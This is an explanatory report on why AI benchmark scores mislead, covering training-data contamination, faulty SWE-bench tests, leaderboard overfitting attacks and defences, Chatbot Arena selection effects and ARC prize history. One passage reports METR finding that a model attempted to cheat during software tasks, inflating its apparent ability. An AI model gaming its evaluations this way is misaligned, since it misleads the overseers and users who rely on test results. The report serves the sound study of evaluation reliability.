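Developers can train a model on tasks much like those in a benchmark without using any of the test questions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that earned good scores more likely. This requires many tasks that a program can score, and benchmarks are made of the same kind of task. Developers pay experts to write these tasks, or they generate them with other models.

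The resulting improvement may be general, or it may depend on the pattern that the tasks share. *Benchmark Contamination* calls the second case distributional. The test items are new, but the training data contains so many items with the same structure that the model can answer without the reasoning the test was meant to require. As evidence, the paper cites models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail if someone changes the names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant clause.

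Searching the training text for wording copied from a test does little to detect tuning to that test. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports one such search. On one benchmark, 27 tasks shared a run of 13 words with the training text, but these were stock strings such as field names and timestamps. Without those tasks, the trained model still scored 11 points more than the original (95% interval 7.4 to 14.9). Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the search would miss a training task with the same structure but different words. The trained models also wrote 1.23 to 2.07 times as much per attempt on the main benchmarks, so part of their improvement may come from working longer.

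*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares the meaning of its 1,535 training tasks with that of 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, which can catch paraphrases. Someone still has to decide how much similarity is too much, because any task that exercises the same skill as a test item will resemble it to some degree.

The public ARC puzzles share a format with the hidden ones, so developers can use them to tune a system to the hidden test. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent each puzzle as a grid of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model still referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

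The colour scheme is public, so this does not suggest that the hidden puzzles leaked. ARC Prize believes that a model trained on enough public puzzles can do unusually well on hidden ones if the two sets are too similar. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls this "knowledge-dependent overfitting" and treats it as a new form of contamination. The foundation says it can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate, or exactly how much it helps. One phrase in a model's reasoning is good evidence of familiarity with ARC, but it can't show how many puzzles the model would have failed without that familiarity.

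### Practice with the format and topic

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on its questions. For instance, a developer might add questions and answers to the first stage of training, or rewrite ordinary text to look more like an exam. The researchers regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models unreliable.

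They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Larger training runs generally produce higher scores, so they controlled for computing power with the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

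where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and r is the score from random guessing. Scores stay at r until log C reaches a threshold c, and then rise at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computing power.

Newer models were ahead by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

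Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to create the gap themselves. They trained a group of older models on the task and compared them with the same models without that training. The task-trained models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and the lead vanished after both groups received the full extra training.

They also changed the format of the questions. In a cloze test, the model never sees a list of options, and the researchers take as its answer whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. They applied both formats to MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of common sense), and ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles).

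| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 to 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Newer models had an advantage only when the options appeared as a list, which suggests that they were better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more. If they had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in either format.

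Before equal training, Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in its early training, had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and Pythia had scored no better than guessing. After equal training, all three families scored nearly the same for a given amount of computing power. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power also shrank, to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

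These results also bear on claims that some abilities are emergent, meaning that small models perform at the level of guessing and larger ones abruptly do much better. On MMLU, older models began to beat guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly 23 times fewer. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computing power then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Part of the jump had therefore come from the format, since the smaller models had apparently learned some of the answers but could not pick them from a list until they had practised.

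The models in this study had at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different for today's frontier models. Like tune-before-test, equal training yields a score for the prepared model. That score is usually more useful for base models, since most people adapt them before using them. A customer who uses a finished model as it comes may care more about the score without preparation.

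### Choosing methods by their effect on the score

A developer can tune a system to a test using only test scores, without training it on anything that resembles the test. Before a large training run, developers commonly try different mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive experiments of this kind.

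If the mixtures are equally good, choosing the one with the best score rewards luck, as with the 27 equal systems described earlier. If they differ, the winner may be better in general or may happen to suit the chosen benchmarks. A developer who makes hundreds of such choices can end up with a model that fits those benchmarks closely, though no single choice looks like tuning and searching the training data would not reveal the fit.

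A test that was not used to develop a system can help show whether the system was tuned to a published test. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), AI agents try to improve a set of training data, using scores on a target task as feedback. *AutoDataBench* then scores the resulting models on a different task that is hidden from the agents. If the target score rises and the hidden score does not, the agents have probably tuned the data to the target. A developer could check its own models the same way, as long as it did not also use the hidden score to choose between them.

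### Exposure and faulty marking in SWE-bench

SWE-bench has had two separate problems, exposure and faulty marking. Exposure tends to raise scores, whereas a faulty test may reject good answers or accept bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for the company in 2024.

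To check whether models had been exposed to the test material, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced details of the original repair for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the official solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check for hints and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples show that all three models had been exposed to some of the material, but they do not establish how many points this added to their scores.

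Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, looking for faulty marking. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one test required a function with a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

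The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that were difficult for the earlier model. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the full 500. A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9% and had risen by only six points in six months, so the leading systems may have had few tasks left that they could fairly be expected to solve.

Exposure can also help a system pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model correctly recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter. This is derivative contamination, since the model could have learned the fact from public release notes without seeing SWE-bench. A better system without that knowledge might have failed the task.

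OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it competes on the benchmark it was criticising. However, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some had overly strict tests, incomplete instructions or misleading descriptions, which tend to make good work fail. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete repair would pass.

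The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests, good guesses about unstated requirements, or earlier exposure to the tasks could each explain this. The July audit looked for faulty tasks and did not try to separate these causes. So a benchmark can be less exposed than its predecessor and still be a poor measure.

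A system may also try to raise its score by cheating during the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's ability.

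### When training for a test is real learning

Developers can reply that practice is how anyone learns. A model that solves arithmetic problems because it trained on many of them can still solve arithmetic problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up and came to see it as a good way to train. The researchers conclude that evaluators should give every model the same preparation, because they cannot reliably detect or prevent training on the test task.

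Tests that differ from the training tasks can show whether training taught a model something useful. *Tmax* (2026) trained Qwen models of several sizes on command-line tasks, and their scores on Terminal-Bench rose, although the largest model's gain was within the noise. The 9-billion-parameter model also improved on other kinds of task and with other harnesses. It began using the command line on geometry problems from a mathematics competition, which the original model had not done. The training may have given it a new skill or only a habit of using a tool it could already handle, but in either case it helped with problems outside the benchmark.

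A fresh copy of a test, such as GSM1k, can reveal memorised questions but is poor at detecting training on similar ones. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K should do well on both sets, because GSM1k deliberately copies that style. The 19-point advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to practice could therefore survive on GSM1k almost intact. Giving every model the same training before comparing them would reveal that advantage, but only a test of reasoning in some other form could show whether the practice had improved the model's reasoning about anything except school mathematics.

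As with chess, how far a gain must carry over beyond the test depends on the claim. A good score on fresh problems shows that a model can do school arithmetic, however it learned, but is weak evidence that it reasons well in general. ARC is stricter because, under Chollet's definition of intelligence, preparation counts against a system even if the resulting skill is real. A model's familiarity with ARC's colours therefore matters more than familiarity with the style of an arithmetic test would.

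## How repeated submissions and selective reporting inflate a leaderboard

Contestants can tune a system to test answers they have never seen, because each score gives them a little information about those answers. If they submit repeatedly and keep whatever scores well, the system will gradually fit the quirks of that test set. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. It can raise a score without improving the system at all, whereas practice on similar tasks at least makes a system better at such tasks.

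### Scoring 60% with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes/no questions behind its public leaderboard and a separate private set that decides the winner. A contestant with 400 submissions can proceed as follows:

1. Answer every question by tossing a coin, submit the answers, and do this 400 times. The scores will average 50%, but a typical one will miss that figure by about 0.6 points.
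2. Keep each set of answers that scored above 50%. In each set that scored below 50%, flip every answer, which turns a score of 49.4% into 50.6%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the 400 sets now give.

Each set is now right on about 50.6% of the public questions, so the correct answer to a question gets about 202.5 of the 400 votes on average, compared with 200 by chance. The count has a standard deviation of 10 votes across questions, so the correct answer gets a majority on about 60% of them. The contestant scores 60% on the public leaderboard but still 50% on the private set, because the public scores contained no information about the private answers.

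If n is the number of public questions and k, the number of submissions, is much smaller, the public score is roughly

1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

so doubling the gain takes four times as many submissions. Simply picking the luckiest of the 400 random sets would give a score of only about 52%. Most of the gain comes from combining hundreds of small clues.

In Blum and Hardt's own version, the attacker discards the low-scoring sets instead of flipping them, which would give about 57% in this example. They tried the attack on 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The public score was strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

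Real contestants do something similar to tossing coins when they try hundreds of small changes to a working system and keep each one that raises the public score.

### How the Ladder limits the damage

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives contestants less information. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed margin, only if it beats the contestant's previous best by that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. A contestant who submits coin tosses can then rarely tell whether a set scored 50.6% or 49.4%, and therefore whether to flip it.

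The proof works by counting what a contestant could learn. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is η, the leaderboard can show at most about 1/η improvements. This limits the number of different histories of feedback, and therefore the number of different systems that the feedback could lead someone to submit. Standard statistics can then bound the largest error over all of those systems. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the best score shown and the true score of the contestant's best submission. With a suitable margin, this error is very likely to be at most on the order of

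(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error on the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public questions. With 4,000 public questions, increasing submissions from 400 to 1,600 roughly doubles the attacker's gain but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 3%.

However, the bound is weak for a contest of this size. With 4,000 questions, 400 submissions and the constants in Blum and Hardt's theorem, it cannot guarantee an error below about 21 points, which is more than the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The theorem is more useful for showing how slowly the risk grows. In their experiment, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Even against a version of the attack designed to exploit it, the error was no more than expected from the luckiest random submission, about 2 points for 400 submissions.

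That experiment used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, requiring a new submission to beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between them. Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on predicting the quality of photographs. Only a few places changed in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Ladder would therefore have harmed honest contestants little, although the contest had shown little overfitting anyway.

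A contestant with several accounts can get around some of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A well-known breach occurred in the ImageNet challenge, a photo-recognition contest that allowed each team two submissions a week to its test server. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, and they barred the team for a year. The extra submissions gave the team more chances to tune to the test, but their number alone does not show how much they raised its score.

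### Kaggle contests and rebuilt test sets

The attack shows what a determined contestant could do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what usually happens, using 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants submit answers for both parts but see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the ranking. A random split makes the two parts about equally hard, so a system that has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

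Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by accuracy (the share of correct answers), public and private scores rose together almost one for one. In the other contest, the organisers had not split the test data into public and private sets properly at random. The average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points in all but five contests, and was about as likely to be negative as positive. Of those five, one was the contest with the faulty split, one had data from only seven people, and three had very small test sets.

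Overfitting was slightly more visible among the systems with the best public scores. In a contest on predicting which insurance policy customers would buy, the top tenth of submissions had public scores about 1 point higher than their private scores. But in a speech-recognition contest, the top systems did about 1 point better on the private part, even though contestants had made 24,263 submissions against a public set of only 3,171 examples. Roelofs and colleagues also compared the gaps between public and private scores with those that random splitting alone would produce. In several large contests the gaps were too big to be chance, especially among the top submissions, although the test rested on idealised assumptions. Some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was typically less than 1 point.

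Small effects can still decide who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on particle physics with almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Changes in rank are weaker evidence than changes in score because noise alone can reorder systems with nearly equal scores. *MS MARCO* (2021) examines a text-search leaderboard where the top system on 5,793 public queries came fifth or sixth on a private set of 45 queries under more thorough relevance judgements. With so few private queries, much of that fall could be chance.

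Larger falls sometimes have other causes. *A Large Multi-Target Dataset of Common Bengali Handwritten Graphemes* (2020) reports that many teams in a Kaggle contest overfitted to the public set. A major reason it gives is that the test data differed somewhat from the training data. About 3.5% of the test samples showed kinds of characters that were absent from the training data.

Many research benchmarks have no private part, so researchers have to build one afterwards. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories that researchers had used for years to choose between systems, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They collected new images as similar as possible to the originals, and a wide range of systems lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. The same group then repeated the original procedures to build new test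 sets for CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

The systems stayed in almost the same order on the new tests, and the better ones lost less. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet. If years of reuse had caused these drops, the systems with the highest scores should have lost the most, because their designers had adapted most closely to the old test. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the systems performed poorly under even this small change. The results do not rule out a modest amount of overfitting that affected all the systems equally.

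A ranking can therefore remain reliable after years of reuse even if the scores are a poor guide to performance on new data. The ranking may still help someone choose between two systems, but a contest with a fixed threshold depends on the scores themselves. ARC Prize set the threshold for its grand prize at 85%. A drop as large as the one on ImageNet would take a system from that score to between 71% and 74%.

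### Why practice was milder than theory

Most contestants use a leaderboard less aggressively than the attacker does. Blum and Hardt point out that a contestant who checks only whether a new version clearly beats the previous best is in effect applying the Ladder voluntarily. Roelofs and colleagues infer from the Kaggle results that contestants found it easier to improve their systems than to overfit substantially to the test.

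Competing systems also tend to make the same mistakes, so luck creates smaller gaps between their scores. Two sets of answers chosen by coin toss disagree on about half the questions. With 4,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Two equally good versions of a real system might disagree on only 5% of the questions, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.35 points. Blum and Hardt saw that the best submissions in the photograph contest tended to fail on the same items.

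Kaggle's rules also give competitors no reason to overfit to the public score, because the private score decides who wins. But a company can get publicity from the public score alone. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are closer to today's AI benchmarks in this respect, because researchers gained prestige from scores on the original test sets. Even so, the rankings changed little on new test sets.

Only part of this evidence applies to language models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that resists adaptive overfitting, while the first version of ARC-AGI had 100 private tasks. Contamination is a separate problem for language models.

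Both parts of a Kaggle test also contain the same kind of question, so comparing scores on them reveals little about how much practice with the format raised those scores. Comparing GSM8K with GSM1k has the same limitation. At most, the evidence suggests that repeated scoring does limited harm when a test set is large and its answers stay hidden.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena should be harder to overfit to than a fixed test because its visitors keep typing in new requests, but a company can still choose which version of its model to put on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models and found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google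 tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of models A and B. It estimates these strengths from visitors' votes and converts them to a points scale, on which a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. Publishing only the best of many results breaks this assumption and tends to inflate the score.

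The size of this effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. They also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the site itself. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so noise easily explains the difference, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained several places. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

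LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and is now called Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy had included rules for testing before release since March 2024. It planned to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and to mark the models it had retired. It also argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly".

Inflation from luck should shrink if the chosen model keeps collecting votes. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each receives 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard deviation of each score is about 8 points, so the best score will be about 16 points too high on average. If the winning version receives another 18,000 votes, the original votes make up only a tenth of the total, and the average error falls to less than 2 points.

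A company that chooses the best of several versions keeps its advantage after new votes come in if the versions really differ. Choosing this way is a legitimate use of a test if Arena's visitors want the same things as the company's customers. But if visitors are too easily impressed by long answers, more votes will not correct a poor choice. Other companies can test only one version, so unequal access can distort the ranking even after luck has averaged out.

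Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Some models appeared in comparisons far more often than others, and the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed 47 as retired. Recent data can help a company prepare because visitors repeat requests. In January, 7.3% of the requests the researchers had collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

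To estimate how much the data might help, they trained three copies of a small language model on different mixtures of Arena data and other material. They used GPT-4o as the judge to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
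|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on requests like Arena's. But MMLU is a poor test of whether the improvement is useful elsewhere, because a model can become much better at conversation without learning more academic facts. Requests from a different chat service would have been a better comparison. The experiment also does not show whether large companies trained on their Arena data in this way.

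Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in comparisons less often than rival models.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, quoted on the blog thezvi, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The "experimental" label was accurate, but many users assumed the score belonged to the version Meta had released.

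LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons to show what voters had preferred. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and announced changes to its policies. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

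This case can be explained without luck, because voters may really have preferred the experimental version. If so, its score fairly measured its popularity on Arena. The score was misleading because Meta used it to promote a release that did not include that version. A rule that the ranked model must be the released one would have corrected the mistake, but more votes or a larger sample of requests would not have.

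### Choosing which tests to report

A company can also mislead without inflating any score, by reporting only the tests on which its model does well. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 20 tests, but the gap between their scores varies randomly from test to test, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one company reports only its five best tests, its model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points on average. The other company can report five different tests and claim an equally large lead. Repeating the tests may not help, because each model may really be better at the tasks its maker chose, even though those tasks aren't representative of all 20.

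*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studies how developers choose the tests they publicise. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

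Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others presented it as a measure of reasoning or of how well a model acts as an agent, and some developers changed their description from one release to the next. A company can therefore use the same score to support different claims. Developers also reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

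Baack and colleagues argue that these benchmarks now serve more to tell a story of progress than to compare models. Their figures are good evidence that comparison is difficult, but weaker evidence that developers hide bad results. Models have different purposes, so a developer may have good reason to use a specialised test that nobody else reports. The study also covered only public announcements, not the more technical model cards, where developers may publish further scores. To measure how much selective reporting makes a model look better, researchers would need to know which other tests its developer ran and how the model scored.

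## Why scores jump after a prize is announced

In early 2024, more than four years after Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, the best system solved about a third of the hidden ones. On 11 June the ARC Prize Foundation launched a contest with over $1 million in prizes. When it closed on 10 November, the best score was 55.5%, and in December a model from OpenAI reached 87.5%. The prize may have caused this rise, but scores can also rise after an announcement because models already had an ability nobody had yet found how to use, because entrants tuned their systems to the test, or because AI was improving anyway. Organisers may also pick problems that are close to being solved, contestants may save results for a deadline, and a scoring rule can make a modest gain look large.

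### The ARC record

Most of the history comes from the foundation's own papers. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) covers the contests up to November 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents the third test, adds the number of teams in 2020 and the first scores on the new games.

| Date | Test | Prize money | Teams | Best score | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | 20% | Contestant |
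| End of 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 in each of 2022 and 2023 | | 33% | Contestant |
| November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | $1.1 million | 1,430 | 55.5% | Contestant |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | | | 87.5% | Laboratory (OpenAI) |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | | | 3% | Laboratory (OpenAI) |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $1 million | 1,455 | 24% | Contestant |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | | | 31%, or 54% with another company's software | Laboratory (Google) |
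| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | $2 million, shared with ARC-AGI-2 | | 0.5% | Laboratory (Anthropic) |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | | | 30.2% | Laboratory (Anthropic) |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | | | 62.7% | Laboratory (OpenAI) |

The contestants' scores come from the private puzzles, while the laboratories' come from the semi-private sets. Every score above 56% came from a laboratory outside the paid contest.

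The amount of prize money poorly predicts when scores rose. The prize fund grew fivefold between 2020 and 2022, but by the end of 2023 the best score had gained only 13 points. The 2025 contest offered about as much as the 2024 contest and drew slightly more teams, but the winners solved less than a quarter of the new puzzles. The larger number of teams also can't explain much of the 2024 jump. If all the teams had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, going from 913 teams to 1,430 would have raised the top score by less than one point on a test of 100 puzzles.

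Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for some time after the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, gives 0.43% for the better of those two models, and the next leader, Opus 4.8, reached only 1.5%. Most of the rise came from models released in July and September. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also reworded its standard instructions during the year to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. The March and September scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

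### Abilities the models already had

If models already had the necessary ability, a single model's score should rise sharply, without further training, once someone finds a better way to use it. Researchers call finding such ways elicitation. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt produced the clearest example in ARC's history within days of the prize's 2024 launch.

Greenblatt used GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI had released the month before. When asked directly for the answer to each puzzle, GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private set and 9% of the public one. Greenblatt instead had it write thousands of short Python programs per puzzle, each a guess at the hidden rule. His software ran every program on the puzzle's worked examples, sent the most promising failures back to the model for repair, and chose among the programs by how well they reproduced the examples. Chollet and colleagues list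 his verified scores as 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public one.

The model was the same in both cases, so 38 points on the semi-private set came from the way he used it. A few days is also too short for AI in general to have improved much. Even the idea dated from 2019, when Chollet suggested that learned models could guide a search through possible programs. By 2024 some models wrote code well, and the prize gave people a reason to try them on ARC.

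Other contestants used the same approach. Jeremy Berman, who had read Greenblatt's account, asked in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* whether frontier models "might actually possess the necessary intelligence" and needed only enough prompting. He reached 53.6% with Sonnet 3.5, which scored 14% when prompted directly.

It is less clear how much of this ability came from the models. A program that fails on the worked examples is wrong, so Greenblatt's software could discard thousands of bad guesses that GPT-4o had no way of recognising by itself. One contestant in 2024 reached 40% without a language model, using brute-force search over a set of hand-written operations. Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, roughly 50,000 times as many as he used. His result is good evidence that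 GPT-4o could often write the right rule somewhere among thousands of attempts, but much weaker evidence that it could tell which attempt was right.

Developers can also build a technique like this into their next model. ARC Prize described Greenblatt's results as "extremely similar" to those of o1, the OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, because accuracy in both rose steadily with each multiplication of computing power. The foundation expects developers to build the best outside techniques into commercial models, as they did with asking a model to think step by step, so a gain that came from elicitation one year can look like general progress the next.

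The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. In this case, some independent evidence suggested that the model already had the ability. OpenAI points out that it had finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.

### Tuning to the puzzle format

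If tuning explains the jumps, contestants should have trained their systems on large numbers of lookalike puzzles, and those systems should do badly when the designers change the kind of puzzle. The training is well documented. Contestants in 2024 could use a collection of 400,000 ARC-style tasks and a program that generates endless new examples of the 400 public training puzzles. MindsAI, the team that reached 55.5%, trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles and on synthetic ones. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), reports that the 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, generated 103,000 valid puzzles.

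OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that it had used three quarters of ARC's public training set to train the version of o3 that scored 87.5%. The foundation says in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it had not tested a version without that training, so it is unknown how much the training contributed to the score.

Contestants might also have tuned their systems to the particular hidden questions. All four contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores on them along the way. *ARC-AGI-2* treats this as a substantial risk of adaptive overfitting, but its figures suggest the effect was small. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 prize money, scored 53.5% on the private puzzles and 56.0% on the semi-private ones. The 2020 winner scored 20% and 17.0% respectively. With only 100 puzzles in each set, differences of two or three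 points are well within chance. If the 2024 winners had mainly tuned their system to the private set, they should have scored much lower on the semi-private one.

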